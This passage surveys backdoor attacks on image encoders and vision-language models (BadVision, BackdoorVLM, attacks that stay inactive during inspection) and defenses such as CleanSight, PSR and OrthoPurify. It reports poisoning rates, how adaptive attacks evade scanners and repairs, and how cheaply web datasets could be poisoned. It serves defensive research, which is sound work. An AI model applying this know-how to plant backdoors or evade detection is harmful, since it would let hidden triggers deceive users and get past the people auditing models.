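The Platonic Defense does much better because the reference encoders never learned the backdoor and still respond to the truck. It does less well against Noisy-Alignment, a data-poisoning attack on image-only encoders, which still had an ASR of 18% after repair. Training the detector and the repair network together reduced this to 4%. With ten steps, which take 36 runs of the repair network, the defense was about as accurate as with any setting tried. Two steps were enough for a plain CLIP backdoor, but they reduced accuracy on Noisy-Alignment's triggered images to 11%.

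### When a reference encoder is backdoored

Trusted encoders are also public downloads, so an attacker may have tampered with one. A reference with a backdoor for a different trigger should do little harm, since it works normally on the image under inspection. References are dangerous if they respond to the same trigger and their outputs shift toward the same target, because those outputs then match the suspect encoder's. This could happen if several groups trained on the same poisoned web data.

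Chen, Dong and colleagues tested this with four references, adding AIMv2 and VLM2Vec to the usual two. The table shows some of the combinations.

| Backdoored references | Triggered images classified correctly | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| DINOv2 | 58.9% | 0.0% |
| SigLIP2 | 32.4% | 25.7% |
| DINOv2 and AIMv2 | 49.1% | 0.0% |
| DINOv2 and SigLIP2 | 4.1% | 70.3% |
| All except SigLIP2 | 34.3% | 3.9% |
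| All four | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The repair depends far more on SigLIP2 than on the other references, possibly because SigLIP2, like CLIP, was trained on images and captions. A backdoor in SigLIP2 alone does more damage than backdoors in the other three together. The defense's default setup uses only DINOv2 and SigLIP2, and the defense failed here when both were backdoored, even with two clean references added. Using more references helps only if the repair doesn't depend mainly on one of them.

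DEFUSE has a simpler form of the same weakness because it relies on a single reference. If DINOv2 had also learned the trigger, it would embed the triggered truck as a banana, and the generator's picture of a banana would seem to match.

In the same test, accuracy was almost the same for every combination of references whether the suspect encoder's embedding was clean or triggered, so the repair seems to take nearly all its information from the references. Someone starting a new project could therefore skip the suspect encoder and use a trusted one. The repair makes more sense for a company that has already built classifiers or a search index on the suspect encoder's embeddings and would have to rebuild them to switch encoders.

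## Defending large vision-language models built on these encoders

In the large vision-language model (LVLM) LLaVA-1.5, an image encoder turns each small square of the picture into a vector, giving 576 vectors in total. A projector, a small two-layer network, converts them into image tokens, which are vectors of the kind the language model normally receives for words. The language model takes in the image tokens and the user's question and writes the answer.

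An LVLM can acquire a backdoor in two ways. The developer may build it on an encoder that already has one, or an attacker may poison the data that someone later uses to fine-tune the projector and the language model. Most LVLM defenses address only the second case.

### A backdoor inherited from the encoder

LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 were trained with their vision encoders' weights fixed, so a backdoor in the encoder would have survived training. The BadVision attack exploits this. It makes the encoder represent triggered pictures as if they were one target photo. Liu and Zhang used 5,000 photos to plant the backdoor in LLaVA's CLIP encoder and MiniGPT-4's EVA encoder. The trigger is faint noise that changes each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

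When BadVision's trigger was added to the images, LLaVA described a bus at a stop as a painting of the Mona Lisa, and MiniGPT-4 described an office as a cat lying on a rug. Liu and Zhang count an attack as successful if the caption mentions the target's main subject, and by this measure the attack success rate was 98% to 100% on five datasets. Many other attacks on LVLMs make the model output a fixed phrase, which a user would probably notice. BadVision's false answers are fluent and stay consistent over a conversation, because the language model works normally but receives features of the wrong image from the encoder.

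Across eight benchmarks, LLaVA's performance fell by an average of 77.6% with the trigger, but by only 1.4 points without it. On two question-answering datasets, LLaVA still answered about 35% of the questions correctly with the trigger present. This overstates how much it understood, because over a third of the questions had only two possible answers. Its accuracy was 54% on those, close to guessing, and 14.7% on open-ended questions. The tampered encoder also worked in the larger LLaVA-13B without further training.

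These results apply to an encoder that an attacker has tampered with directly. Liu and Zhang also tried two attacks that poison CLIP's training data, and neither raised the similarity between triggered images and the target photo by more than about 0.03. Poisoned captions link the trigger to a concept such as "banana" and contain little detail about any one photo, so it is less clear what an LVLM would answer if its encoder had learned a backdoor from poisoned web data.

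DECREE, which scans an encoder for a small pattern that makes all embeddings alike, detected BadEncoder in both encoders but missed BadVision in both. The patterns it recovered from the BadVision encoders had relative sizes of 0.22 and 0.50, well above its detection threshold of 0.1. BadVision evades the scan because its training runs a similar search and teaches the encoder to ignore any patterns it finds other than the real trigger. Liu and Zhang consider DECREE the only suitable scanner here. Checking inputs is more promising, as BackdoorIDS caught most of BadVision's triggered images on LLaVA.

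### A backdoor planted during fine-tuning

Companies often adapt an LVLM to their own task by fine-tuning it on examples of images, questions and answers. An attacker can poison those examples or run the fine-tuning service. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) is a benchmark of 12 such attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It covers five goals:

- Targeted refusal: the model refuses to answer.
- Malicious injection: the model answers normally and then adds the attacker's text, such as an advertisement.
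- Jailbreak: the model follows harmful requests that it should reject.
- Concept substitution: the model replaces one concept with another in an otherwise normal answer.
- Perceptual hijack: the model describes the attacker's chosen image instead of the real one, as with BadVision.

The benchmark's fine-tuning data contains 20,000 clean samples, and in the main test about 1% of the data was poisoned. The table shows the ASR (%) for some of the triggers on LLaVA.

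| Trigger | Refusal | Injection | Jailbreak | Substitution | Hijack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 73.0 | 98.4 |
| Patch | 0.0 | 0.0 | 32.3 | 17.1 | 0.6 |
| Blended | 97.3 | 93.5 | 95.4 | 70.2 | 93.8 |
| SIG | 0.0 | 0.0 | 31.0 | 25.1 | 8.6 |
| Patch and text together | 100.0 | 99.2 | 99.9 | 77.5 | 98.7 |

Text triggers worked almost every time except for substitution, and the results on Qwen were similar. The patch and SIG triggers mostly failed. Their 31% to 32% success rate for jailbreaks was only slightly above the 26% to 28% of harmful requests that the same models followed without a trigger. The blended trigger worked well on LLaVA but succeeded only 30% to 72% of the time on Qwen. When an attack combined text with an image trigger, the model learned mainly from the text.

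A patch can work much better under other conditions. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, reached an ASR of 99% with a patch on the same LLaVA model by poisoning 10% of 3,000 samples. That is about 300 poisoned samples, compared with roughly 200 in the benchmark, so the number of poisoned samples can't explain much of the difference in ASR. The difference may come from the higher poisoning rate, or from Yang and colleagues training only the projector while the benchmark trained the whole model.

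Checking the fine-tuning data for wrong answers would catch many of these attacks, but not all. In *CBV*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) altered only the images and left every caption correct, and they report an attack success rate above 80% on four large vision-language models.

### Comparing attention to the image and to the prompt

For each word it writes, a language model divides its attention among the earlier tokens. In the middle layers of an LVLM, the image tokens normally get much less attention than the user's prompt. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that a trigger reverses this in a backdoored LLaVA. Attention moves from the prompt to the image tokens that contain the trigger, an effect the paper calls attention stealing.

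One of their experiments suggests that this shift activates the backdoor. Distorting the pixels greatly reduced the ASR of a backdoored CLIP model but barely affected LLaVA's. Spreading attention evenly over all image tokens, however, stopped LLaVA's backdoor from working, even though the trigger was still fully visible.

Their defense, CleanSight, checks each image while the model is in use. An attention head is one of several units in a layer that compute attention separately. For head $h$ in layer $\ell$, CleanSight computes

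$$
S^{\ell,h}=\frac{\text{attention to all image tokens}}{\text{attention to all prompt tokens}}
$$

and collects these ratios from a few middle layers into a list $s$. It has already measured the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each ratio on clean images, and it scores the new image by

$$
d(s)=\left\lVert\frac{s-\mu}{\sigma}\right\rVert_2 .
$$

Suppose there are only two heads, with clean means of 0.2 and 0.5 and standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.1. An ordinary image with ratios of 0.25 and 0.4 is one standard deviation from each mean, so its score is 1.4. A triggered image with ratios of 0.5 and 0.9 is six and four standard deviations from the means, so its score is 7.2. CleanSight flags images that score above the 99th percentile for clean images, so it should wrongly flag about 1% of clean images.

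When CleanSight flags an image, it finds every image token whose attention is above a second threshold in at least one head, and blocks the later layers from using those tokens. The model still answers, using the remaining tokens.

The default for this second threshold is 0.0001. If an image with 576 tokens gets just 6% of a head's attention, its average token is above that threshold, so CleanSight may remove much of the picture along with the trigger. Zhang, Yang and colleagues report that answers about triggered images remain good, perhaps because the earlier layers have already passed on information about the image.

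Yang and colleagues ran CleanSight's published code on LLaVA, using 200 clean images for calibration. It reduced a patch trigger's attack success rate from 99.4% to 0%. TrojVLM, an attack that inserts the attacker's phrase into an otherwise normal caption, still worked on 11.7% of images, down from 100%. They suggest that TrojVLM disturbs attention less because most of the answer still describes the picture. With CleanSight, each answer took 2.2 seconds instead of 1.5.

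Later tests in *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fit this pattern. CleanSight's AUC was at least 0.99 for the patch, blended, WaNet and ISSBA triggers (ISSBA, like SSBA, varies its trigger from image to image). It was 0.85 for TrojVLM and 0.89 for VLOOD, another attack designed for LVLMs. Neither paper's tests are independent, since Zhifang Zhang and Lei Feng co-wrote both papers and the CleanSight paper.

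CleanSight is also poorly suited to text triggers. It might flag one, because its score rises when attention moves in either direction, but removing image tokens would leave the trigger in the prompt.

### Resetting the most sensitive channels

CleanSight has to run on every query and leaves the backdoor in the model. Two other methods repair the projector once, before deployment. Both require the projector's weights from before the suspicious fine-tuning.

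The first is Perturb-Select-Restore (PSR), from *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It relies on backdoored projectors being unusually sensitive to changes in their weights. The researchers changed each weight in several LLaVA projectors by up to 10%, choosing the most harmful changes. The loss on clean images rose more for three backdoored projectors than for a clean one, in both captioning and question answering. The researchers don't explain why.

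PSR looks for the fragile parts of the projector. Each layer has many output channels, and each channel is a single number computed from one row of the weight matrix and a bias. PSR multiplies the output of channel $i$ by $\theta_i(1+\delta_i)$, where $\theta_i$ is a robustness score between 0 and 1 and $\delta_i$ is a disturbance of at most 0.016 in either direction. It then repeats two steps 1,000 times on clean samples:

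1. With the scores fixed, search for the disturbances that increase the loss $L$ the most.
2. With the disturbances fixed, adjust the scores to reduce

$$
L(\theta,\delta)+0.5\,L(\theta,0)+0.006\sum_i\theta_i .
$$

Lowering a channel's score reduces the first term if disturbing that channel does a lot of damage. The second term protects channels that the model needs on ordinary images, and the third pushes all the scores down. Finally, PSR resets the 30% of channels with the lowest scores in each layer to their pre-trained weights and biases. It discards the scores and leaves the other channels unchanged.

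The tests used 256 clean examples, two models (LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B), two tasks and six attacks. PSR reduced the ASR to 1.7% or less in all 24 combinations. The table gives the captioning results for Qwen. "Random" means resetting the same number of channels chosen at random, and "largest weights" means choosing those with the largest weights. CIDEr scores a caption by the phrases it shares with human-written captions of the same image, and higher is better.

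| Attack | ASR: no defense | Random | Largest weights | PSR | CIDEr before and after PSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.3% | 53.5% | 36.7% | 0.9% | 128.4, 124.4 |
| Blended | 91.7% | 16.4% | 17.9% | 1.7% | 127.7, 123.0 |
| ISSBA | 91.3% | 38.3% | 23.1% | 0.0% | 128.1, 126.0 |
| WaNet | 95.6% | 47.6% | 45.2% | 0.0% | 121.7, 126.1 |
| TrojVLM | 97.4% | 67.8% | 15.8% | 0.3% | 126.1, 125.4 |
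| VLOOD | 91.5% | 22.4% | 19.9% | 0.0% | 127.7, 127.3 |

PSR's choice of channels clearly matters on Qwen. It matters less on LLaVA, where undoing almost any third of the fine-tuning is enough to stop some attacks. Resetting random channels reduced the patch attack's ASR in captioning from 99.4% to 0.7%, about the same as PSR. For VLOOD, however, random resets left an ASR of 34%, compared with 0.3% for PSR.

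Accuracy changed little except in question answering on LLaVA after the VLOOD attack, where it fell from 41.6% to 26.6%. The share of channels to reset is a compromise. Resetting all of them on Qwen removed the backdoor completely but also erased what the model had learned in fine-tuning, and CIDEr fell to 68.8.

The PSR paper also tests attackers who know the method. The strongest attacker simulates PSR during training and tries to make the backdoor survive it. After the real repair, the ASR was at most 2.9%. This is encouraging, but for three of the four triggers the ASR was lower than for the ordinary attack, so the simulation may have imitated the real repair poorly. If so, a better simulation could produce a stronger attack.

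### Removing directions that clean training doesn't use

Yang and colleagues developed the second repair method, OrthoPurify. It examines how fine-tuning changed each weight matrix. Write $W$ for the suspect weights and $W_{\text{pre}}$ for the pre-trained ones, so the change is $\Delta W=W-W_{\text{pre}}$. Singular value decomposition, which the spectral-signature method also uses, finds the input directions to which $\Delta W$ responds most strongly. For each matrix, OrthoPurify takes four steps:

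1. Find the ten strongest input directions of $\Delta W$.
2. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the pre-trained projector for eight steps on 64 clean samples, and find the ten strongest directions of that change.
3. Compare the two sets using principal angles. An angle near 0° means that both changes use the direction, and an angle near 90° means that only the suspect one does.
4. Collect the suspect directions with angles above 50° as the columns of a matrix $D$, and compute

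$$
W_{\text{repaired}}=W-\Delta W\,DD^{\top}.
$$

Suppose a layer has three inputs. Clean fine-tuning mainly changes how it responds to the first and second, while the suspect fine-tuning mainly changes how it responds to the first and third. Both changes include the first direction, so its angle to the clean set is 0°. The third direction is at 90° to both clean directions, so OrthoPurify removes it. If one row of $\Delta W$ is (0.3, 0, 0.4), the repair leaves (0.3, 0, 0).

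After OrthoPurify's repair, the layer responds to the removed input directions exactly as the pre-trained layer did. The method is therefore closely related to PSR, which resets some of a layer's outputs instead of its response to some of its inputs.

Eight steps of clean training are enough for OrthoPurify, though far too few to produce a good model, because it needs only the main directions of the change, which settle early. After two steps, the suspicious directions it found had a similarity above 0.97 to those found with a fully trained clean model.

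Yang and colleagues tested OrthoPurify on the same two models, two tasks and six kinds of attack as the PSR paper, and it reduced the ASR to 0% in every combination. The repair took 46 seconds on one consumer GPU, and in a separate test eight clean samples were enough. As a control, they removed the same number of directions, chosen at random from the ten strongest. The average ASR was between 37% and 71%, depending on the attack, so the choice of directions matters.

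They also tested four older repair methods, and none worked reliably. However, for the blended trigger in LLaVA captioning, plain fine-tuning on clean data left an ASR of 93% in their test but 0% in the PSR paper's test.

OrthoPurify usually preserved performance, but some drops were larger than its paper's summary suggests. On question answering, it lowered the score of a LLaVA model backdoored by the VLOOD attack from 70.2% to 61.4%, and that of a LLaVA model with no backdoor from 71.0% to 66.9%. The method found directions to remove in all the clean models tested, so defenders can't use it to determine whether a model has a backdoor.

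The captioning results on Qwen are weak evidence that the repair preserves what fine-tuning taught the model. Except after the VLOOD attack, Qwen's CIDEr was between 66 and 79 before the repair and between 65 and 74 afterwards. Qwen with its pre-trained projector scored 68.8 in the PSR paper, so discarding the fine-tuning would probably have lowered the score only slightly. LLaVA is a better test because fine-tuning raises its captioning score. Its CIDEr was 122 to 132 after the repair.

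An attacker can weaken OrthoPurify by penalizing changes outside the directions that clean training uses. The table shows the ASR of a patch trigger on LLaVA at some of the penalty strengths Yang and colleagues tried.

| Strength of the penalty | No defense | Threshold 50° | Threshold 30° | Threshold 20° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | 97.7% | 95.3% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
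| 0.25 | 99.2% | 95.3% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.27 | 93.8% | 91.4% | 10.9% | 0.0% |
| 0.28 | 5.5% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The attack almost completely defeats the default threshold of 50°. A threshold of 20° stops it but lowers CIDEr by up to 8.5 points. Yang and colleagues recommend lowering the threshold if the defender suspects an adaptive attacker, but the defender can't tell from performance on clean images that the default has failed. A cautious defender would start with a low threshold and raise it only if the model loses too much accuracy.

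They argue that the attacker faces an unavoidable trade-off, because a stronger penalty destroys the backdoor itself. Their evidence comes from one trigger on one model, where the ASR falls from 94% to 6% between two nearly identical settings. Such a sudden drop could depend on details of the training, and a more careful attacker might avoid it.

### When the pre-trained weights already contain the backdoor

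Both repair methods need trustworthy pre-trained weights. The PSR paper tests only backdoors in the projector, but Yang and colleagues apply OrthoPurify to LLaVA with a BadVision encoder. The attack success rate fell from 96.9% to 6.8%, not far above the 2.7% false-alarm rate they report on clean inputs, and captions were as good as before.

That test compares the tampered encoder with the original CLIP encoder. A defender who has a trusted copy of the original doesn't need OrthoPurify here, because LLaVA uses the encoder without changing it and the defender can put the original back. The method is more useful when someone has fine-tuned the encoder for a good reason and the defender wants to keep most of the changes. In a CLIP image classification test, OrthoPurify reduced a patch's ASR from 95.3% to 0% with no loss of accuracy.

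If the encoder's original publisher trained it on poisoned data, or planted the backdoor deliberately, there is no clean version to compare it with. The LVLM's encoder is identical to the official release, so $\Delta W$ is zero and OrthoPurify has nothing to remove. PSR would reset parts of the projector to values learned from the backdoored encoder's output. Neither repair changes how the encoder responds to a triggered image.

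CleanSight probably wouldn't help against an attack like BadVision either. The language model receives image tokens that resemble those of an ordinary photo of a cat, so there is no obvious reason for its attention to concentrate on a few of them. The CleanSight paper excludes this case by assuming that defenders can compare the encoder with its official release, but that comparison helps only if the release is clean.

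A developer who chooses an encoder for an LVLM therefore still depends on the defenses for encoders.

### A backdoor that is inactive during inspection

Defenders usually test an LVLM with all of its image tokens, but companies that run these models often discard most of the tokens to save computation. Zhang, Huang and colleagues show that a backdoor can exploit this difference. Their attack had an ASR below 1% when the model received every token, and above 92% with each of seven common methods for discarding tokens.

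Existing defenses did badly against this attack. Six detectors, including CleanSight, had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.67 when they ran with all the tokens. CleanSight's was 0.58, far below its results on older attacks. Four repair methods left the attack success rate between 67% and 99%. One of them, ProjLens, looks for the backdoor in the projector's weights, as OrthoPurify does.

Knowing about the attack helped the defender only partly. When the researchers ran the same defenses with most of the tokens discarded, the best detectors reached AUCs of 0.87 and 0.89. However, CleanSight reached only 0.60, and every repair left an ASR above 50%. They recommend that defenders inspect a model under the settings in which it will run.

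The tests don't include PSR or OrthoPurify. In the main experiments the attack changes only the projector, so restoring the pre-trained projector would remove the backdoor and everything else the model learned in fine-tuning. It isn't clear whether a partial reset would be enough. PSR chooses its channels by how the model behaves on clean images with all tokens present, when this backdoor is inactive. OrthoPurify compares weights, which are the same whether or not the backdoor is active, but it would still have to separate the attacker's changes from the useful ones.

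## What the tests show about models at full scale

Most tests of these defenses used encoders much smaller than the largest ones now available, and all used far less data for training or fine-tuning. The table gives the test conditions for ten defenses. "Outputs" in the access column means the defender needs only the encoder's embeddings.

| Defense | Largest model tested | Data that planted the backdoor | Clean data needed | Access needed | Adaptive attack tried |
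|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAO filter | ViT-B/16 | 2.3 million pairs, from scratch | none | training data | yes |
| RoCLIP | ResNet-50 | 1 million pairs, from scratch | none | training data | yes |
| DECREE | OpenAI's CLIP | ImageNet, fine-tuning | about 50 images | weights | yes |
| CleanCLIP | OpenAI's CLIP | 3 million pairs, from scratch; 500,000, fine-tuning | 100,000 to 250,000 pairs | weights | by others (BadCLIP) |
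| PAR | ViT-L/14 | 402,000 pairs, fine-tuning | 250,000 pairs | weights | yes |
| InverTune | ViT-B/16 | 500,000 pairs, fine-tuning | 50,000 images | weights | yes |
| BackdoorIDS | LLaVA | tampered image encoder | none | outputs | no |
| Platonic Defense | ViT-B/16 | ImageNet; 60,000 pairs for CLIP | part of ImageNet, two trusted encoders | outputs | yes |
| PSR | Qwen3-VL-8B | fine-tuning of the projector | 256 examples | weights, before and after fine-tuning | yes |
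| OrthoPurify | Qwen3-VL-8B | 3,000 samples, fine-tuning of the projector | 64 examples | weights, before and after fine-tuning | yes |

ViT-B/16, the largest encoder in several rows, has about 86 million parameters, while Google's largest SigLIP 2 encoder has about a billion and Meta's largest DINOv3 encoder has about seven billion. Google trained SigLIP 2 on roughly 10 billion images, over 4,000 times as many as in Huang and colleagues' copy of CC3M. Meta trained DINOv3 on about 1.7 billion images without captions. The public dataset LAION-5B lists five billion images, which Carlini and colleagues estimate at several hundred terabytes.

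Nobody seems to have tested any of the ten defenses on a poisoned SigLIP 2 or DINOv3 encoder. Chen and colleagues used a small SigLIP 2 encoder and a small encoder from DINOv2, DINOv3's predecessor, but only as trusted references for checking other models. The scanner AMDET comes closer, since its tests included the original SigLIP's text encoder, where it missed more backdoors than in CLIP.

A "yes" in the last column doesn't always mean that the defense faced a hard test. The attack on the DAO filter was unrealistic, and the one on PAR was simple. The attacks on DECREE and OrthoPurify were more serious, and both got past the defenses' default settings. But the adaptive attack on DECREE was tested only on small CIFAR-10 encoders, and the one on OrthoPurify with only one trigger on one model.

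### Do the defenses get worse on larger encoders?

Several defenses did worse on vision transformers, the type of network that the largest SigLIP 2 and DINOv3 encoders use, than on ResNet-50. DAO had to discard far more clean data to catch the patch trigger with ViT-B/16 than with ResNet-50, although the poisoning rates also differed. InverTune reduced clean accuracy by three percentage points on ResNet-50 and seven on ViT-B/16. PAR reduced it by about four points on ResNet-50 and almost eight on ViT-L/14. These comparisons involve few models and mix the effect of size with that of network type, so they don't establish a trend, but they suggest that results on ResNet-50 may not carry over to a much larger transformer.

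The Platonic Defense relies on agreement between separately trained encoders, and Chen and colleagues cite evidence that this agreement grows as models become more capable. They also compared eight trained models and found substantial agreement, whereas untrained networks of the same designs hardly agreed at all. The defense should therefore improve with scale, because better encoders should make a disagreement caused by a trigger easier to notice.

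The same argument doesn't extend to the method's repair step, which takes nearly all its information from the reference encoders. If someone downloads an encoder because it is better than every other public one, the references will be weaker, and the repaired embeddings may lose that advantage. The method therefore seems more useful for detection than for repair on a new, very large encoder.

### Weak models trained from scratch and strong models poisoned later

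To make a backdoored CLIP model affordably, researchers can either train one from scratch on a few million image-text pairs, some of them poisoned, or fine-tune OpenAI's released model on poisoned data. The ResNet-50 models that Huang and colleagues trained from scratch on CC3M had a zero-shot accuracy of about 17% on ImageNet, while those that Sun and colleagues poisoned by fine-tuning had an accuracy of about 58%.

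Training from scratch is the right test for filtering and robust training because it shows whether a model learns the backdoor while it is learning everything else. It also reproduces an attack in which the attacker plants data but has no access to the model. However, nobody would use a model with 17% accuracy, and its embeddings may behave differently from those of a good one. More data improves accuracy quickly. With the patch trigger, Huang and colleagues' ResNet-50 reached 27% when trained on CC12M and 30% when trained on RedCaps. Most attacks remained easy to detect at this modestly larger scale, but the clean-label patch became harder to detect.

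Testing on a weak model also makes it hard to judge how much a defense reduces accuracy. If accuracy falls from 17% to 16%, the loss is one percentage point but 6% of the original accuracy. The same defense might lower a strong model's accuracy by one point or by four.

Fine-tuning a released model is the right way to test defenses meant for someone who downloads weights from a stranger. Sun and colleagues assume that the attacker fine-tunes the original CLIP weights on poisoned data, so their test model closely resembles what such an attacker would publish. The test also shows whether a repair preserves abilities that CLIP learned from 400 million image-text pairs.

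But tests on this kind of model provide little evidence about poisoned web data. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the attacker poisoned 1,500 of the 500,000 fine-tuning pairs (0.3%). Those pairs were 0.0004% of all the data the model had trained on, but they came at the end of training, in a small dataset where they were relatively common. The tests can't show whether 1,500 poisoned pairs scattered among the original 400 million would have planted the same backdoor.

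Backdoors planted in a short fine-tuning run may also be easier to remove. In Xun and colleagues' tests, plain fine-tuning on clean pairs nearly eliminated the WaNet backdoor from such a model. It barely affected WaNet in the models that Bansal and colleagues trained from scratch, although their tests also used less clean data. Defenses that repair fine-tuned models well may therefore work less well on models that learned a backdoor in pre-training.

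No one has tested repairing a strong model that learned its backdoor while being trained from scratch. Researchers could partly fill this gap without training a new model. The OpenCLIP model trained on CC12M, which anyone can download, already responds to the birthday-cake pattern, an accidental backdoor. Trying CleanCLIP, PAR or InverTune on it would show whether they can remove a backdoor learned in pre-training. CC12M is small, though, so this would not show whether they work on models trained on billions of images.

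### The cost of larger tests

Training is the main reason the tests are small. Huang and colleagues estimate that one attack on CC3M takes about 100 hours on an Nvidia A100, a data-center GPU, and one on CC12M about 400. They break down the cost of reproducing their whole study as follows:

| Part of the study | A100 GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Nine attacks on CC3M, two encoders each | 1,800 |
| Running the detectors on CC3M | 288 |
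| Filtering and retraining | 900 |
| Eight attacks on CC12M, with detection | 3,712 |
| Total | 6,700 |

The first row is the total for 18 training runs of 100 hours, one for each combination of attack and encoder. The budget therefore doesn't cover repeated runs, and a single model can be unusually easy or hard to defend by chance.

If GPU time grows in proportion to the number of pairs, training the same small encoder with the same setup for 30 passes over 400 million pairs would take about 17,000 GPU-hours based on the CC3M figure, or 13,000 based on the CC12M figure. That one run would use about two to two and a half times as many GPU-hours as the entire study, and a larger encoder would need more.

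Running the DAO filter on a dataset of 400 million pairs takes much less compute than testing the filter properly. Scoring CC3M took 15 minutes on four GPUs, or one GPU-hour, so scoring the larger dataset would take about 174 GPU-hours. A company would also have to train the filter's ResNet-50 on the suspect data, but this might take little compute compared with training a billion-parameter encoder.

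The large encoder could learn a backdoor that the small one misses. Carlini and Terzis found that larger networks learned the patch backdoor more reliably. If the ResNet-50 used for filtering fails to learn a rare trigger, the filter will probably keep the poisoned images. Nobody has measured how often this happens when the final encoder is ten or a hundred times larger than the ResNet-50.

### What a 5% error rate means for 400 million images

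Detection rates that look good in a paper can still produce many false alarms in a large dataset. Suppose 1,000 of 400 million images are poisoned, and a filter catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the clean images. The filter would miss 50 poisoned images and flag about 20 million clean ones.

| | In the dataset | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned images | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
| Clean images | 399,999,000 | about 20 million | about 380 million |

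Only about one in 21,000 of the removed images is poisoned. People could not check the removed images by hand, and the filter would remove almost the same number if the dataset contained no poison. The filter can reduce the risk from an attack, but the dataset's owner can't use it to determine whether one took place.

Losing 20 million images may not affect average accuracy much. Huang and colleagues removed 10% of CC3M with little harm, partly because many of the removed images were useless placeholders. But an outlier filter removes unusual images, so the losses would probably affect rare subjects most, and a benchmark of common objects could miss the damage. Carlini and colleagues cite a related warning from critics of LAION-400M that careless filtering can erase marginalized people's experiences from a dataset.

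The 50 poisoned images that remain would probably be too few for an ordinary patch backdoor, since even 75 samples had a weaker effect in Carlini and Terzis's larger datasets. They could still be enough for targeted poisoning, which worked with only three samples in some models from the same study.

An attacker who expects a filter that catches 95% of poisoned images can plant more of them. For 300 to remain, they would need to plant 6,000, or 0.0015% of LAION-400M. Carlini and colleagues could have controlled 0.01% of that dataset, about 40,000 images, by buying domains for $60 a year. The filter would leave 2,000 of those. Someone who buys a domain can't change the captions, so only some of the 40,000 images would suit a particular target, but at that price an attacker could easily afford more domains.

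The number of clean images discarded depends heavily on the filter's false-alarm rate. DAO's rate for the patch trigger on ResNet-50 was 0.28%, which would mean discarding about 1.1 million clean images instead of 20 million. On ViT-B/16 it was 30%, which would mean discarding about 120 million. The same number of poisoned images would remain in either case, since both rates are for a filter that catches 95% of them. Comparing filters at 99% or 99.9% detection would be more useful for large datasets.

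### What a 1% false-alarm rate means for a million inputs

A detector that checks images while the model is in use has a similar problem. If a service receives a million images, ten of them with a trigger, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of clean images, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms. Even if it catches all ten triggered images, only about one alarm in a thousand will be correct.

A false-alarm rate of 1% is good for these defenses. CleanSight sets its threshold to flag roughly that share of clean images, while BackdoorIDS flagged 26% of clean images in its BadCLIP test on ViT-B/32. At that rate, a million clean images would produce about 260,000 false alarms. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.001%.

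The usual tests are too small to show that a detector's false-alarm rate is as low as 0.001%. At that rate, a detector would wrongly flag about one image in 100,000, and ImageNet's standard test set has only 50,000. Even if a detector flagged none of those images, its true rate could still be as high as 0.006% (at 95% confidence), or 60 false alarms per million inputs. A company could measure the rate more precisely on its own traffic, if it can assume that almost none of those images contain a trigger.

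If each false alarm blocks a user or goes to a person for review, 10,000 per million may be too many. CleanSight instead lets the model answer without the suspicious image tokens, so a false alarm does less harm as long as the answer stays correct. For such a defense, the model's accuracy on flagged clean images is a better measure than the number of false alarms.

### Does a larger dataset need more poisoned samples?

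Evidence from language models suggests that an attacker doesn't need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, although many people assume so. If the percentage were fixed, growing datasets would offer some protection, because 0.01% of 10 billion images is a million images.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using compute efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. For each of these eight setups, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

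Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of the model's text, a measure of how hard it is to predict, with and without the trigger. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

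With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked about equally well even though the second share is more than 20 times smaller. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models make up for the extra clean data by learning more from each example.

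In further experiments on other behaviors, the attack's success again depended more on how many poisoned samples the model had seen than on their share of the data. In one, the researchers continued training a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger, varying the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%. In another, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to follow harmful requests only when a trigger was present.

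The experiments were limited to models with at most 13 billion parameters, and most of the evidence on scale comes from a backdoor that only produces gibberish. More training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a speed that depended on how the poisoned samples had been mixed into the data. A backdoor that a model learns early may therefore fade before training ends.

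No comparable experiment seems to exist for image-text models. Carlini and Terzis come closest. They found that 300 patched images worked about equally well in datasets of 50,000 and 3 million pairs. That range is wider than in the language-model study, but it ends at 3 million, and the weaker result with 75 images suggests that the required number may rise slowly with dataset size. Huang and colleagues' attacks on CC12M don't settle this, because they kept the percentage of poisoned images the same as on CC3M, so the number grew with the dataset. The targeted poisoning on LAION-400M used a much larger dataset, but it had no trigger and didn't compare dataset sizes.

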